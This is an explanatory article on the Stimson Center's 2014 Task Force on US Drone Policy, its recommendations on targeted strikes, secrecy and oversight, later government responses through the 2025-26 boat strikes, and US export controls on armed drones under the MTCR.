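# The Stimson Center's Task Force on US Drone Policy and its later work on armed drones

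## Why was the task force set up, and what did it conclude about armed drones?

In 2013 the Stimson Center, a nonpartisan think tank in Washington, convened the Task Force on US Drone Policy to study how the United States uses, oversees and exports armed drones, which are remotely piloted aircraft that carry weapons. All ten members had experience in the US executive branch. *Recommendations and Report of the Task Force on US Drone Policy* (2014) accepted armed drones as legitimate weapons and defended them against several common criticisms. It objected to Washington's use of them in a long and mostly secret campaign of killing in countries where the United States was not openly fighting a war.

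### The strikes and the law behind them

The panel concentrated on targeted strikes, which are planned lethal attacks on particular people or groups, here mostly terrorism suspects. Few people objected to the use of drones to support US troops in Afghanistan and Iraq. The dispute was over their use in places such as Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia, which the panel described as outside "traditional" or "hot" battlefields, though it noted that neither term has a fixed legal meaning.

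According to the Stimson Center's *An Action Plan on U.S. Drone Policy* (2018), which uses counts by the New America Foundation, President George W. Bush authorized 49 strikes in Pakistan and Yemen. President Obama authorized more than 550 in those two countries, Somalia and elsewhere between January 2009 and January 2017. By 2014, on the estimates the task force used, US drones had killed 2,000 to 4,000 people in Pakistan and several hundred in Yemen. The CIA conducted most of the strikes as covert action, in which the government intends to keep its role hidden. Of roughly 400 strikes, the administration had officially acknowledged four, all involving American citizens.

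Under domestic law, the government relied on the Authorization for Use of Military Force (AUMF), which Congress passed days after the attacks of September 11, 2001. It permits force against those who planned, committed or aided the attacks. The Obama administration read it to also cover al-Qaida's "associated forces", and apparently used that reading to justify strikes on al-Shabab militants in Somalia.

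The US government made two arguments under international law. The first was that the United States is in an armed conflict with al-Qaida, and the law of armed conflict lets a party to a war kill enemy fighters because of who they are, whatever they are doing at the time and without a hearing. The second was that a state may use force in self-defense to stop an imminent attack. The US government holds that it may do so in another country that is "unwilling or unable" to act. Critics reply that the law of armed conflict does not apply in places like Yemen, and that international human rights law, which does apply there, permits killing only to prevent an imminent threat to life.

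Obama's Presidential Policy Guidance of May 2013 brought practice somewhat closer to the stricter standard, though his administration did not accept that the standard applied. Outside areas of active hostilities, a target had to pose a "continuing, imminent threat" and capture had to be infeasible. Officials also needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilian would be harmed.

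### Origin, members and method

In a speech at the National Defense University on May 23, 2013, Obama defended drone strikes as legal and life-saving and promised to review proposals for oversight beyond reporting to Congress. The Stimson Center announced its task force the following week and planned a 15-month study. The Stimson Center's *High-Level National Security Experts Release Comprehensive Recommendations On Obama Administration’s Drone Policy* (2014), a press release issued a year later, presented the work as an answer to the president's call. Lincoln Bloomfield, Stimson's chairman and a panel member, gave a simpler reason in McClatchy Tribune's *America Should Set Standards for Drone Use* (2014): the public still had many questions, partly because the government had been so "tight-lipped".

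General John Abizaid, a former head of US Central Command, and Rosa Brooks, a Georgetown law professor who had advised the Pentagon's policy chief, chaired the panel. David Barno had commanded coalition forces in Afghanistan. Philip Mudd had been deputy director of the CIA's Counterterrorist Center, and Jeffrey Smith the agency's general counsel. John Bellinger had been the State Department's legal adviser under Bush. Janine Davidson and Missy Cummings were former military pilots. Davidson had gone into defense planning and Cummings into engineering research. Bloomfield and Peter Lichtenbaum had worked on arms and export policy at the State and Commerce departments. Rachel Stohl, an arms-trade specialist at Stimson, directed the project.

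Three working groups of outside experts wrote background papers over the year, on military utility and economics, on ethics and law, and on export controls. The Stimson Center's *Ethics and Law* describes that group's task as examining the sovereignty of the countries where strikes took place, as well as the laws of war and human rights. The participants included people from Human Rights Watch, the International Committee of the Red Cross, Lockheed Martin and General Atomics, which made the Predator drone. The task force's ten members reached their own conclusions and made eight recommendations on strikes, research, exports and civil aviation. They left some subjects for a possible later report, including the killing of US citizens, the exact scope of the AUMF and autonomous weapons.

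Much of the report's credibility came from who signed it. Just Security's *Analysis of the Stimson Drone Task Force Report* called it a "forceful critique" and noted that, unlike many earlier critical reports, it was entirely the work of former military and government officials.

### Charges the panel rejected

Brooks told NPR that the panel's most important goal was to "demystify drones". Fewer than 1 percent of the Pentagon's more than 8,000 drones carried operational weapons at any given time. The armed ones were vulnerable to air defenses, so they were mostly limited to places where the host government acquiesced or had no sophisticated defenses.

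Philip Alston, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, and Hina Shamsi of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had warned of a "PlayStation mentality" among crews who kill by joystick from thousands of miles away. The panel replied that snipers and cruise missiles also kill from a safe distance, and that drone crews see more of the result than a jet pilot does, since they may watch a man's daily life for weeks before killing him. Its only source for the effect on crews was a newspaper report about stress among Air Force operators, which is thin support. Distress after a killing is also little evidence of how readily officials authorize one, and those officials are usually not the people watching the screen.

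The panel was most confident in rejecting the charge that drones kill disproportionate numbers of civilians, which it wrote "has little basis in fact". It reasoned that the missile, typically a Hellfire, is equally accurate from a manned or an unmanned aircraft, but a drone can watch a target for hours or weeks with cameras sharp enough to show faces, so its crew can tell fighters from bystanders and wait for the bystanders to leave. The panel also claimed that drones had killed few civilians compared with other weapons, "including manned aircraft", and that the toll had dropped sharply.

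The report gave figures for the drop, citing in an endnote the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British organization that compiles reports of strikes. The last column here is calculated from the other two.

| Year (Pakistan) | Strikes | Civilian casualties | Casualties per strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 100 | about 100 | about 1 |
| 2011 | 75 | 52–62 | 0.7–0.8 |
| 2012 | 50 | 4–5 | about 0.1 |
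| 2013 | 27 | 0 | 0 |

The endnote gives 2009 as the peak year for strikes in Pakistan, but the main text gives 2010, and the panel warned that these figures came from data it had already called flawed. Even so, the decline is too steep to be explained by rounding.

The Stimson Center report gives no casualty figures for its comparison of drones with manned aircraft. The claim is an inference from what the sensors can do. A fair test would compare both kinds of strike in the same theater and under the same rules, because the type of aircraft is only one of many differences between a drone attack on a house that analysts have watched for a month and a jet's attack in support of troops under fire.

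Independent counts do not settle the matter either. The Bureau estimated that strikes in Pakistan had killed between 416 and 951 civilians, including up to 200 children. Peter Bergen of the New America Foundation, whom the panel quotes, counted 93 militant leaders, at least 2,200 foot soldiers, at least 339 civilians and at least 230 other people killed in Pakistan and Yemen. On those minimums, civilians made up about 12 percent of the dead, or 20 percent if all the "other" people were civilians. Leaders made up about 3 percent. The counts depend heavily on how each group labels the dead. New America counts them as militants when two or more news reports do so, even if other reports just say "people". The Bureau writes "alleged militants", saying it does not know who most of the dead are. The administration had published no estimate to compare with either count.

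By 2018 Stimson had become more cautious. The 2018 Stimson Center plan argues that once a government has decided to use force, the likelihood of civilian deaths depends on the rules for using force and the intelligence behind each strike, not on anything inherent in drone technology. The plan adds in a footnote that drone strikes may be more precise than manned ones, but that precision does not help when the intelligence has identified the wrong person. The figures from Pakistan fit this view rather well, since casualties per strike fell from about one to none in four years while the general type of aircraft stayed the same. But the task force had credited both better technology and tighter targeting rules, and the data cannot separate their effects.

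### How drones enabled the campaign

The task force rejected most criticisms of drones as a technology. It found that they raise few new legal or moral questions, since a missile from a drone is subject to the same law as a missile from a jet. Its central argument was that drones lowered the risks of an attack, so officials took up tactics that they would probably otherwise have rejected as too risky or politically unacceptable. In Yemen, for example, a manned airstrike on a suspect would generally have carried an unacceptable risk to civilians, and a ground raid would have carried a similar risk while also endangering US troops. A drone put no American at risk, and because it was hard to see, the host government could deny that it had agreed to the strike. The panel concluded that drones did not "cause" the killing campaign but "enabled" a much larger one.

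The main evidence is a statistic from the political scientist Sarah Kreps, in *The Foreign Policy Essay*, that drones accounted for about 98 percent of an estimated 465 targeted killings that the United States carried out away from battlefields between November 2002 and early 2014. The 465 must be operations rather than deaths, since the dead numbered in the thousands.

The figure shows that the campaign was, in practice, a drone campaign, but it can't show whether the campaign would have happened without drones. If officials had been determined to kill the same people anyway and simply chose the best tool, drones would still account for nearly all the strikes. The argument depends on what would have happened without drones, and the panel admitted in an endnote that it could not be certain, because political leaders might have thought al-Qaida dangerous enough to justify the same number of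 strikes by jets or commandos. In later lecture slides, Kreps asked whether one can picture 500 special forces raids or 500 F-16 strikes in place of the drones. Most readers will find that hard to picture, and their intuition is reasonable evidence, though it is not a measurement.

The United States had armed drones throughout the Bush years and authorized 49 strikes, then more than ten times as many under Obama. A larger fleet may explain part of the rise, but having the weapon was clearly not enough, and presidential policy explains much of it. This timing is consistent with the word "enabled", but not with anything stronger.

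If drones are more precise but lead to hundreds of strikes that nobody would otherwise have ordered, they can kill fewer civilians per strike and still increase the total killed. The panel did not draw this conclusion, though its two claims together allow it.

### The strategic risks

The task force thought the drone campaign might be succeeding tactically but failing strategically. Brooks told NPR that a government can have tactical successes and "a lot of dead bad guys" and still see the problem spread, because its roots are political. The panel noted that extremist groups once confined largely to the Afghan-Pakistani border now operated from Nigeria to Iraq. That growth had many causes, so on its own it is weak evidence of whether strikes helped or hurt. Research on the effects of strikes was divided. An Army War College study by James Igoe Walsh found that strikes in Pakistan had no apparent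 effect on insurgent violence in Afghanistan, and that strikes that killed militants were followed by more insurgent violence within Pakistan. Daniel Byman argued in *Foreign Affairs* that the strikes worked. The panel concluded that strikes do good in some circumstances and as much harm as good in others. It criticized the government because, as far as the panel knew, it had never done a systematic cost-benefit analysis.

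The task force highlighted three dangers. One was that frequent strikes weaken the norm against states using force on each other's territory, particularly where consent is unclear. Pakistan's parliament and courts had declared the strikes unlawful while some Pakistani officials continued to cooperate. In Yemen, the president approved the strikes, but many Yemenis felt he did not speak for the population.

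The panel's second worry was blowback, the hostility that strikes create. It may come from bereaved families and tribes as well as from allies. In February 2014, for example, the European Parliament voted 534 to 49 for a resolution condemning US drone strikes. Allied governments that fear liability in their own courts may stop sharing the intelligence that targeting depends on.

The last danger was a slide into continual or wider war. Because drone missions are cheap and put no pilot at risk, they tempt a government to pursue people it would otherwise leave alone. An adversary may also shoot down a drone more readily than a manned aircraft, and so start a cycle of retaliation. Killing militants does not resolve the political problems that produced them, so the threat and the pressure to keep striking persist. Obama came to share at least part of this fear. In a 2016 remark that Kreps quotes,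 he said he could foresee a president able to "carry on perpetual wars all over the world", many of them covert, without democratic debate.

### Legality and the rule of law

The panel called the government's legal theories "plausible" and disagreed with critics who said the strikes were illegal. If the United States is at war with al-Qaida, the law of armed conflict allows it to kill members without trial, and the law of self-defense provides a second legal basis for the strikes. The panel's members had all worked in the executive branch and believed that officials chose targets in good faith. They were inclined to think that most of those killed would look like legitimate targets if the evidence were public.

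They then argued that a practice can be legal and still fail the rule of law. They used the US Army's definition of the rule of law, under which everyone, including the state, answers to laws that are public, equally enforced, independently adjudicated and consistent with human rights. They gave the example of a villager in Yemen. Because the targeting criteria are secret, he cannot find out whether he would become a target by attending a meeting where an al-Qaida member was present, selling someone a vehicle, or putting up a relative who had joined an armed group. If the intelligence against him is wrong, no court will hear him. Yemeni courts cannot bind the US government, and distance, cost and doctrines such as the state secrets privilege keep him out of US courts.

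The panel traced the gap to the age of the law. The 1949 Geneva Conventions were written for uniformed armies and wars with a beginning, an end and a location. In a conflict with a loose network that has none of these, words like "combatant" and "battlefield" have no stable meaning, and a government can apply them almost as it likes. The panel concluded that it would be "difficult" to call the strikes consistent with core rule of law norms. Bellinger (2014), in *Report of the Stimson Center Task Force on Drone Policy*, wrote more cautiously that a long-term secret program "may not be consistent" with them.

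Some critics thought this conceded far too much. Christof Heyns, Alston's successor at the UN, had already said that some strikes might be war crimes. In *EPIC FAIL*, the philosopher Laurie Calhoun (2016) called the report "rather gentle" and complained that it affirmed the government's right to kill by remote control. She attributed this to the panel's membership, saying that the government had picked its members to assess its own program, but it was Stimson that convened the panel. The ACLU of Texas was friendlier and observed that many of the recommendations echoed the ACLU's longstanding criticisms.

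Critics can find a better argument in the panel's endnotes. Whether the strikes are lawful acts of war depends heavily on whether the armed conflict with al-Qaida extends to Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia, and the panel writes in one note that it does not intend to take a position on that. In another, it concedes that the United States "stands increasingly alone" in its reading of the law. "Plausible" therefore means that a competent government lawyer could defend the strikes, which is a much weaker claim than that they were lawful.

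### The warning about precedent

Secrecy and elastic legal categories matter more because other countries can use them too. Abizaid and Brooks warned in an op-ed, reprinted in part in The Dish's *An Unmanned Journey Down A Slippery Slope* (2014), of a precedent that "repressive regimes around the globe will undoubtedly exploit". The Stimson Center report gives a hypothetical example, written within months of Russia's annexation of Crimea, in which Russia begins killing opponents of the annexation with drones. It announces that the dead belonged to terrorist groups with which it is in an armed conflict. When other governments ask for proof, Russia answers in the words US officials had used, that disclosure would expose sources and methods. The panel asked how the United States could credibly condemn this.

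One can object that Russia does not need American permission to kill people, and the panel offered no evidence that a precedent would change a determined government's mind. The example better illustrates what the United States loses, because a government that has claimed the right to kill on secret evidence is in a weak position to demand evidence from others.

In 2014 few states could have followed the US example. Kreps counted only Israel, China and perhaps Iran, besides the United States, as having built their own advanced armed drones, and thought further spread could be avoided. In 2017 the Center for a New American Security's *Drone Proliferation* reported that more than 30 countries had armed drones or were developing them. The first country Stimson named as following the US example was an ally, Britain. The 2018 Stimson Center plan noted that when Britain killed one of its own citizens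 in Syria with a drone and cited self-defense, it was following the precedent of the US strike on the American cleric Anwar al-Awlaki in Yemen.

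## What did Stimson recommend on secrecy and oversight, and what did governments do?

The task force did not ask Washington to stop targeted strikes. It wanted the government to explain them, count the dead and let outsiders check its work. Its eight recommendations were to:

1. review the costs and benefits of targeted strikes;
2. acknowledge strikes afterwards, and publish figures and the legal basis for them;
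3. transfer strikes from the CIA to the military;
4. create an independent commission to review them;
5. develop international norms for lethal force outside traditional battlefields;
6. plan research on drone technology;
7. reform export controls;
8. speed up the admission of civil drones to US airspace, which the law required by September 30, 2015.

### A review and an end to routine secrecy

The panel proposed that several agencies jointly study how past strikes had affected terrorist groups' morale and recruiting, opinion in the communities that were hit, and cooperation from allies. The agencies would also compare strikes with other ways of fighting terrorism in each country and write guidelines on when to use strikes. Congress would receive the full study, and the public would receive an unclassified version.

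The panel accepted secrecy before and during an attack. It recommended that the government normally acknowledge the attack afterwards, and that officials who wanted to keep it secret justify that decision and review it every year. It also wanted the president to publish the approximate number and general location of strikes, how many people had died and which organizations they belonged to, how many of the dead were civilians and who they were, and how many strikes the CIA and the military had each conducted. A separate public report would explain the legal basis for the strikes, because the panel objected to a long-term killing program "based on secret rationales".

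The panel also wanted the United States to stop promising foreign governments that it would keep its strikes secret. This part of the advice probably had the most serious drawback, because deniability had helped host governments tolerate the strikes. The panel allowed for rare exceptions, but a government that consents to strikes only if they are kept secret will want an exception nearly every time.

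### Two agencies and two sets of committees

Before the CIA conducts a covert strike, the president must sign a document called a finding. According to the task force, the agency has to notify only the "Gang of Eight" in advance: the party leaders in both chambers of Congress and the senior members of the two intelligence committees. The full intelligence committees are told afterwards. The law bars the military from covert action but lets it keep "traditional military activities" secret and unacknowledged. The Pentagon reports those to the armed services committees instead.

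A strike in Yemen could therefore be equally secret whether the CIA or the military ran it, but different members of Congress would learn of it. The CIA and the military usually planned strikes together, so an administration could assign a strike to whichever one answered to the more accommodating committee. The panel called this risk "forum shopping".

Congress had tried to strengthen its oversight. In February 2014 Carl Levin, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, sought a joint classified hearing with the intelligence committee on both programs. The White House refused to give his committee's members the clearances they needed. A 2013 law required the Pentagon to notify the armed services committees after every targeted strike outside Afghanistan and to explain how it chose targets, but the Pentagon did not fully comply.

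The panel recommended a single system under military command, with the CIA supplying intelligence. Outsiders knew roughly how the military worked. Several agencies vetted a target, lawyers advised at each step, and a named commander answered for the result. Outsiders could not tell who was responsible for a CIA strike. But a transfer would give up the presidential finding and the notice to the intelligence committees that come with CIA strikes, and the military could still strike in secret. Without the panel's disclosure rules, the transfer would mostly have shifted the secrecy from the CIA to the military.

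The proposed commission would have covered both agencies. The president would create it by executive order and appoint members with experience in the military, intelligence, diplomacy, law and human rights. They would hold security clearances, serve fixed terms and have their own staff and budget. They could inspect government documents, interview officials and choose past strikes to examine for legality, effectiveness and civilian deaths. They could also recommend policy changes and payments to bereaved families. At least once a year they would report to the president and both sets of committees, with an unclassified version for the public.

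Under the panel's proposal, the commissioners would have no role in approving strikes and no power to enforce their findings. The president could remove material on intelligence sources and methods, or material covered by executive privilege, before Congress saw a report. Because the commission would rest on an executive order, the next president could abolish it with another.

The panel wanted the United States to lead talks with its allies on international norms. These norms would at least require states to make their rules on lethal force clear and public, adopt safeguards against error and abuse, and let impartial bodies investigate credible complaints. The United States did not meet these conditions in 2014, so it would have had to make its own program more open before it could credibly ask other states to meet them.

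### The 2016 report card

In February 2016 Stimson graded the Obama administration's progress. An A meant that the government had implemented every element of a recommendation, an F meant no discernible progress, and a U, for "unknown", meant too little public information to judge. Stohl, who had directed the task force, was the main author. According to Stimson's *Obama Administration Receives Poor Grades On Reforming U.S. Drone Policy* (2016), task force members gave input, but the task force as a whole did not endorse the grades. But a Truthout article, which Stimson excerpted on its own site in *Stimson’s “Grading Progress on US Drone Policy” report cited in Truthout*, credited the grades to the task force.

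| Goal | Grade | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Cost-benefit review | U | No public sign of one |
| 2. Transparency overall | D | Few documents released |
| – acknowledging strikes | C | Some progress, but officials remained reluctant |
| – publishing strike data | F | Not even regular totals |
| – publishing the legal basis | F | No detailed public report |
| 3. Transfer to the military | D | Few public steps |
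| 4. Oversight overall | F | No robust public mechanism |
| – independent commission | U | No public sign of work on it |
| 5. International norms | D | Little beyond the export policy |
| 6. Research strategy | U | No public sign of one |
| 7. Export reform | C | New export policy in 2015 |
| 8. Civil airspace | C | Draft rules and a registry for small drones |

Stimson's headline count was three C's, three D's, three F's and three unknowns. That count gives sub-goals the same weight as the recommendations they belong to, so transparency is counted four times and accounts for two of the three F's. Only one of the eight recommendations, the one on oversight, received an F. The record was still poor, but the headline count makes it look somewhat worse than the grades for the eight recommendations do.

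In *Grading the Obama Administration's Progress on Drone Policy*, Stohl (2016) used only public information and noted that the administration might have done more in secret. She wrote that the few documents made public had been released mostly under court order. When the administration announced that a strike had killed two hostages, the American Warren Weinstein and the Italian Giovanni LoPorto, it did not give the precise location or confirm that a drone had carried it out.

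### What Obama released in his last year

Stohl listed six steps that Obama could take before leaving office. By the end of 2016, Obama had taken some version of four. He published casualty figures, his 2013 guidance and a legal report, and he began talks on norms through the Joint Declaration on armed drone exports. He did not publish a strategic review or create a commission.

On July 1, 2016, President Obama signed Executive Order 13732. It told agencies to investigate reports of civilian deaths, to consider credible information from outside groups, to acknowledge responsibility and offer condolence payments, and to publish yearly totals of strikes and deaths outside areas of active hostilities. The government released its first totals the same day, reporting that 473 strikes from January 2009 to the end of 2015 had killed 2,372 to 2,581 combatants and 64 to 116 civilians. The Bureau of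 Investigative Journalism's lowest estimate for Pakistan alone was 416 civilians, though its count began in 2004.

The official figures could not settle that disagreement. They combined seven years and several countries, so nobody outside government could match a death to a strike. A commentary in Common Dreams (2016) pointed out that the summary left out injuries and did not explain any of the civilian deaths it reported. The order also told agencies to acknowledge deaths only "as appropriate and consistent with mission objectives", which gave the CIA wide discretion to stay silent.

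In August 2016 the government released a redacted version of Obama's 2013 Presidential Policy Guidance. In December, a few weeks before Obama left office, it published a single report on the legal and policy basis for using force. The report came close to what the task force had asked for two and a half years earlier.

It is hard to show that Stimson caused any of this. The government released the guidance because the ACLU had sued for it. Lisa Monaco, Obama's counterterrorism adviser, announced in early March that the administration would release the casualty figures. That was less than two weeks after the report card, and agencies rarely clear such a decision that fast. Obama had also called for more transparency in a speech at West Point a few weeks before the task force reported. Other groups wanted the same disclosures and kept asking for them. In the Sana'a Center's *Out of the Shadows*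 (2017), a Yemeni father whose son had died in a 2013 strike said, "We want to know why our son got killed".

Stimson's own evidence of its influence mostly shows that the report drew attention. It quotes the Guardian journalist Spencer Ackerman, who thought the 2014 report indicated "a shift in elite consensus" on drones. He may well be right, and a panel of generals and CIA veterans probably made disclosure easier for officials to defend. But every step Obama took in 2016 had other plausible causes. The executive branch did least on the recommendations that would have reduced its control, such as the commission and the transfer from the CIA.

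### Trump's first-term reversals

Obama had made most of these changes on his own authority, so his successor could undo them the same way. In 2017 President Trump replaced the guidance with looser rules, the Principles, Standards, and Procedures. Stimson's 2018 action plan described three changes, based on press reports: a target no longer had to pose an imminent threat, commanders needed only "reasonable certainty" that the target was present, and senior officials in Washington reviewed fewer strikes, leaving more decisions to commanders. The requirement of near certainty that no civilian would die reportedly remained.

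Trump also shrank the territory that the stricter rules covered. They applied only outside "areas of active hostilities", a label the president controls. In March 2017 he applied that label to parts of three Yemeni provinces and signed a similar directive for Somalia. The United States carried out 22 strikes in Somalia in his first year, compared with 21 in total from 2011 to 2016. The administration missed the May 2018 deadline for the yearly casualty report.

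Stimson wrote the plan with advice from a new study group. The group included four members of the original task force, but also Hina Shamsi of the ACLU, whose "PlayStation mentality" charge the task force had rejected, and Andrea Prasow of Human Rights Watch. On transparency, Stimson asked Trump to publish any new rules, keep Obama's executive order and add the number and location of all drone strikes to the yearly report. On accountability, it wanted several agencies to keep vetting each target and the government to investigate civilian deaths better. Where official and outside counts differed widely, it wanted the Director of National Intelligence to arrange an independent review of the strike and share the results. It also wanted Congress to hold public hearings and publish what the strikes cost.

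The plan's recommendations leave out two of the main ideas from 2014, the standing commission and the transfer of strikes to the military, although Stimson was worried that the CIA's role was growing again. Stimson concentrated instead on saving Obama's safeguards, which Trump was dismantling.

In March 2019 Trump revoked the requirement to publish the casualty reports. A commentary in Common Dreams (2019) argued that even a flawed official count had been worth having. The Pentagon still had to give Congress a yearly report on civilian casualties because the defense act for 2018 required one. That law did not cover the CIA, whose strikes the task force had most wanted to make public.

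### From drones to lethal force

In 2021 Stimson broadened its focus beyond drones with *A New Agenda for US Drone Policy and the Use of Lethal Force*, by Stohl and Shannon Dick, a research analyst. The paper treats the drone as the best-known symbol of a larger problem. Its introduction argues that two decades of strikes had made an exceptional tactic normal, so that secret killing spread to new places and to groups with little connection to the September 11 attacks. Stimson had moved some way in this direction in 2020 with *Exception(s) to the Rule(s)*, a report on how the CIA and special operations forces escape the usual rules on civilian harm and disclosure.

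The new focus fit the evidence better, because rules about drones will not much restrain a president who can loosen them or reclassify a country while using the same aircraft. The 2014 task force had set aside the scope of the AUMF, the 2001 law behind the strikes, but Stohl and Dick now wanted Congress to repeal it. In *Congress's role in ending the 'forever wars'*, published in The Hill, they proposed that any replacement name the theaters of conflict, expire on a set date and require a vote before the president adds a new enemy group. They also wanted Congress to make the executive branch publish its legal opinions. In 2021 the government still kept the full list of groups covered by the 2001 law in a classified annex, as Crisis Group noted in testimony to Congress.

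In 2018 Stimson urged Trump to follow the review procedures in Obama's guidance, but by 2021 Stohl and Dick had become more critical of Obama's rules. In *Redraw the Limits on Lethal Force Against Terror Groups* (Defense One, 2021), they told President Biden to resist reviving Obama's approach and feared that he would "simply modify" the program. They also repeated the first recommendation of 2014. According to the Stimson Center's *The Long Shadow of 9/11 on Decisions to Use Lethal Force*, the White House had still not, to Stimson's knowledge, reviewed whether the strikes worked.

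Biden largely did what they had feared. On taking office he required the military and the CIA to get White House permission for strikes outside war zones. The ACLU, in Common Dreams (2021), dismissed this interim limit as no substitute for ending the killings. In October 2022 he signed permanent rules that restored much of Obama's system. The president had to approve the people on the target list, and operators again needed near certainty that they had the right target and that no civilians would be harmed. Strikes to defend partner forces, which were common in Somalia, did not need the same approval. The government kept the text classified at first and released a redacted version in 2023.

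Those rules lasted just over two years. In February 2025 CBS News reported, citing US officials, that Trump had again lifted limits on strikes and raids outside conventional battlefields and widened the range of people commanders could target.

### The boat strikes

On September 2, 2025, US forces destroyed a boat in the Caribbean that they suspected of carrying drugs. Forty-one minutes later they fired again and killed two survivors clinging to the wreckage. It was the first attack in a campaign that was still under way at the end of 2026. Walsh (2026), of the Washington Office on Latin America, counted 63 official videos in nearly 11 months, showing the deaths of 221 people in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific. Ceder (2026), in *US kills 6 in alleged drug boat strike as legal concerns persist*, reported another attack on November 30.

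The administration's legal case closely resembles the one the task force examined in 2014. In his first letter to Congress, Trump claimed self-defense against cartels with "paramilitary capabilities" and said that some states in the region were unable or unwilling to stop them, as the Atlantic Council's *Was Trump's strike on an alleged Venezuelan drug boat legal?* recounts. In later notices, the administration added that the United States was in an armed conflict with unnamed cartels and that the smugglers were unlawful combatants.

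The domestic legal basis for strikes on drug smugglers is weaker than it was for strikes on al-Qaida. Obama could cite the 2001 Authorization for Use of Military Force, though he stretched it. Trump relied on his constitutional powers and on his designation of cartels as terrorist organizations, which permits sanctions and prosecutions but does not by itself authorize killing. The international legal argument is also weaker, because al-Qaida had attacked the United States and meant to do so again. Drug smuggling, however deadly the drugs are, is a crime that coast guards have long handled by stopping boats and arresting crews.

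Chatham House's *Attacks on ‘drug boats’ are pushing the US away from the consensus* (2025) says of the self-defense, terrorism and armed-conflict arguments that "None are convincing". *The Law on Targeting Shipwrecked Drug Traffickers*, written by lawyers for Just Security, says the armed-conflict rationale "fails on every level". The task force had feared that repressive governments abroad would borrow US arguments. In this case a later US president used them to justify attacking a new kind of target, much as Stohl and Dick had warned in 2021 when they wrote that exceptional powers were becoming routine.

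The campaign also exposes a weakness in the 2014 advice. The military conducts these strikes, as the panel wanted. Officials announce them promptly, with a death toll and a general location, whereas by June 2014 the Obama administration had acknowledged only the deaths of four US citizens. On those points, Trump's record would earn a better grade than Obama's did. But a video of an exploding boat does not show who was aboard or what they had done, and the administration did not publish the July 2025 directive that authorized force against the cartels. The video Trump posted of the first attack left out the second strike, which the public learned about from news reports. Besides numbers, the panel had asked for the identities of dead civilians and a detailed legal explanation, which would let someone contest a killing.

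Congress has not stopped the campaign. In September 2026, the senior Democrats on four House committees, including armed services and intelligence, introduced a resolution to end it (House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats, *Ranking Members Meeks, Smith, Himes, and Thompson Introduce War Powers Resolution*, 2026). Bert, a retired Coast Guard rear admiral, argued in *Congress Has the Authority to Stop Extrajudicial Killings at Sea* (2026) that a united Congress could use the annual defense authorization act instead. In 2014, a draft of that act would have withheld a quarter of one Pentagon office's budget until the military explained how it chose its targets.

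## Who should be allowed to buy armed drones, and on what terms?

The task force warned that other governments would copy American strikes, and most of them would first have to buy the drones. In 2014 the main international limit on sales of large drones was the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), which seven countries founded in 1987 and now has 35 members. It is an informal agreement rather than a treaty, and no inspectors or courts enforce its guidelines. Members adopt the guidelines and a shared list of equipment by consensus, but each government makes its own licensing decisions.

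### Why a missile agreement covers drones

The founders wanted to stop the spread of missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons. They estimated that a simple nuclear warhead weighed about 500 kg and that 300 km was the shortest range that would matter in a regional war. A system that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km belongs to Category I, the strictest class, and members should refuse nearly every request to export one. Officials call this the "strong presumption of denial". Systems with the range but not the payload fall into Category II, where governments have much more discretion.

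The regime covers drones because a pilotless aircraft can fly one way into its target, as a cruise missile does. It does not cover manned aircraft, however much they can carry. A government that followed its guidelines could therefore sell an ally F-16 fighters but would normally have to refuse to sell it a large drone.

By the US Air Force's figures, the MQ-9 Reaper carries up to about 1,700 kg and has a range of about 1,850 km. That is more than three times the payload threshold and six times the range threshold, so the Reaper is clearly in Category I. A swarm of 200 small drones that each carry 5 kg for 50 km could carry 1,000 kg in total, twice the threshold, and hit 200 different places. But the MTCR measures each aircraft separately, and each of these drones has a hundredth of the threshold payload and a sixth of the threshold range, so none of them is in Category I.

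Small drones can also do strategic damage without much range. On June 1, 2025, Ukraine attacked several Russian airbases with more than 100 drones that it had smuggled into Russia over several months. The attack reportedly damaged 41 aircraft, including about a third of Russia's nuclear-capable bombers, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook summary (SIPRI 2026).

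### Recommendation 7

The task force wanted the government to study the market before it changed the rules. Officials would find out what drones other countries inside and outside the MTCR were selling, how US controls affected American manufacturers, and whether the presumption of denial still slowed the spread of large drones. The panel suspected that the presumption might be speeding that spread, because keeping American companies out of the market gave other countries a reason to build their own.

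Pending that study, the Stimson Center report suggested keeping the presumption but defining what could overcome it. Officials would weigh how the buyer's intended use would help or harm security, the particular drone's features, and the benefit to American industry and its technological lead. The last is a poor test of whether a sale is wise, since almost any sale benefits the seller's industry.

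The panel also wanted controls to depend on speed, visibility to radar, the ability to swarm, surveillance sensors, armor and defenses against anti-aircraft fire, as well as payload and range. Under this system, a stealthy drone with a 400 kg payload could face stricter controls than a slow, conspicuous one with a 600 kg payload, and swarming drones would no longer escape controls just because they are small. The panel suggested that American companies might also sell "UAV services", so that a foreign government could use a drone without owning or controlling it.

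The panel thought "severe restrictions" might be right for armed combat drones, partly because buyers had few other suppliers. But by June 2017, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), China had sold armed drones to nine countries, including Egypt, Nigeria, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. At least 16 countries had them. A scarcity of suppliers was therefore no longer a reason for restrictions, though the panel's security concerns still applied.

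### Four changes in US policy

In February 2015 the Obama administration issued a separate export policy for military drones. It kept the presumption of denial and allowed sales of armed drones only between governments, through the Pentagon's foreign military sales program. Buyers had to accept four principles of proper use:

- They would follow international law, including the law of armed conflict and human rights law.
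- They would use armed drones only when they had a lawful basis for force, such as self-defense.
- They would not use drones for unlawful surveillance or unlawful force against their own people.
- They would train operators, as appropriate, to reduce the risk of unintended harm.

Stimson's report card gave this policy a C. The principles put some limits on buyers, but a buyer that wanted to kill suspects in a neighboring country could cite the same broad idea of self-defense that the United States used in Yemen.

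In April 2018 the Trump administration revised the policy to help American manufacturers. It allowed direct commercial sales, in which the company negotiates with the foreign buyer and the State Department licenses the deal. It also made enhanced end-use monitoring optional. In such monitoring, US officials check after delivery where the weapons are and how the buyer is protecting them. The buyer still had to promise to use the drones properly, but US officials could now be less sure of finding out if it broke that promise.

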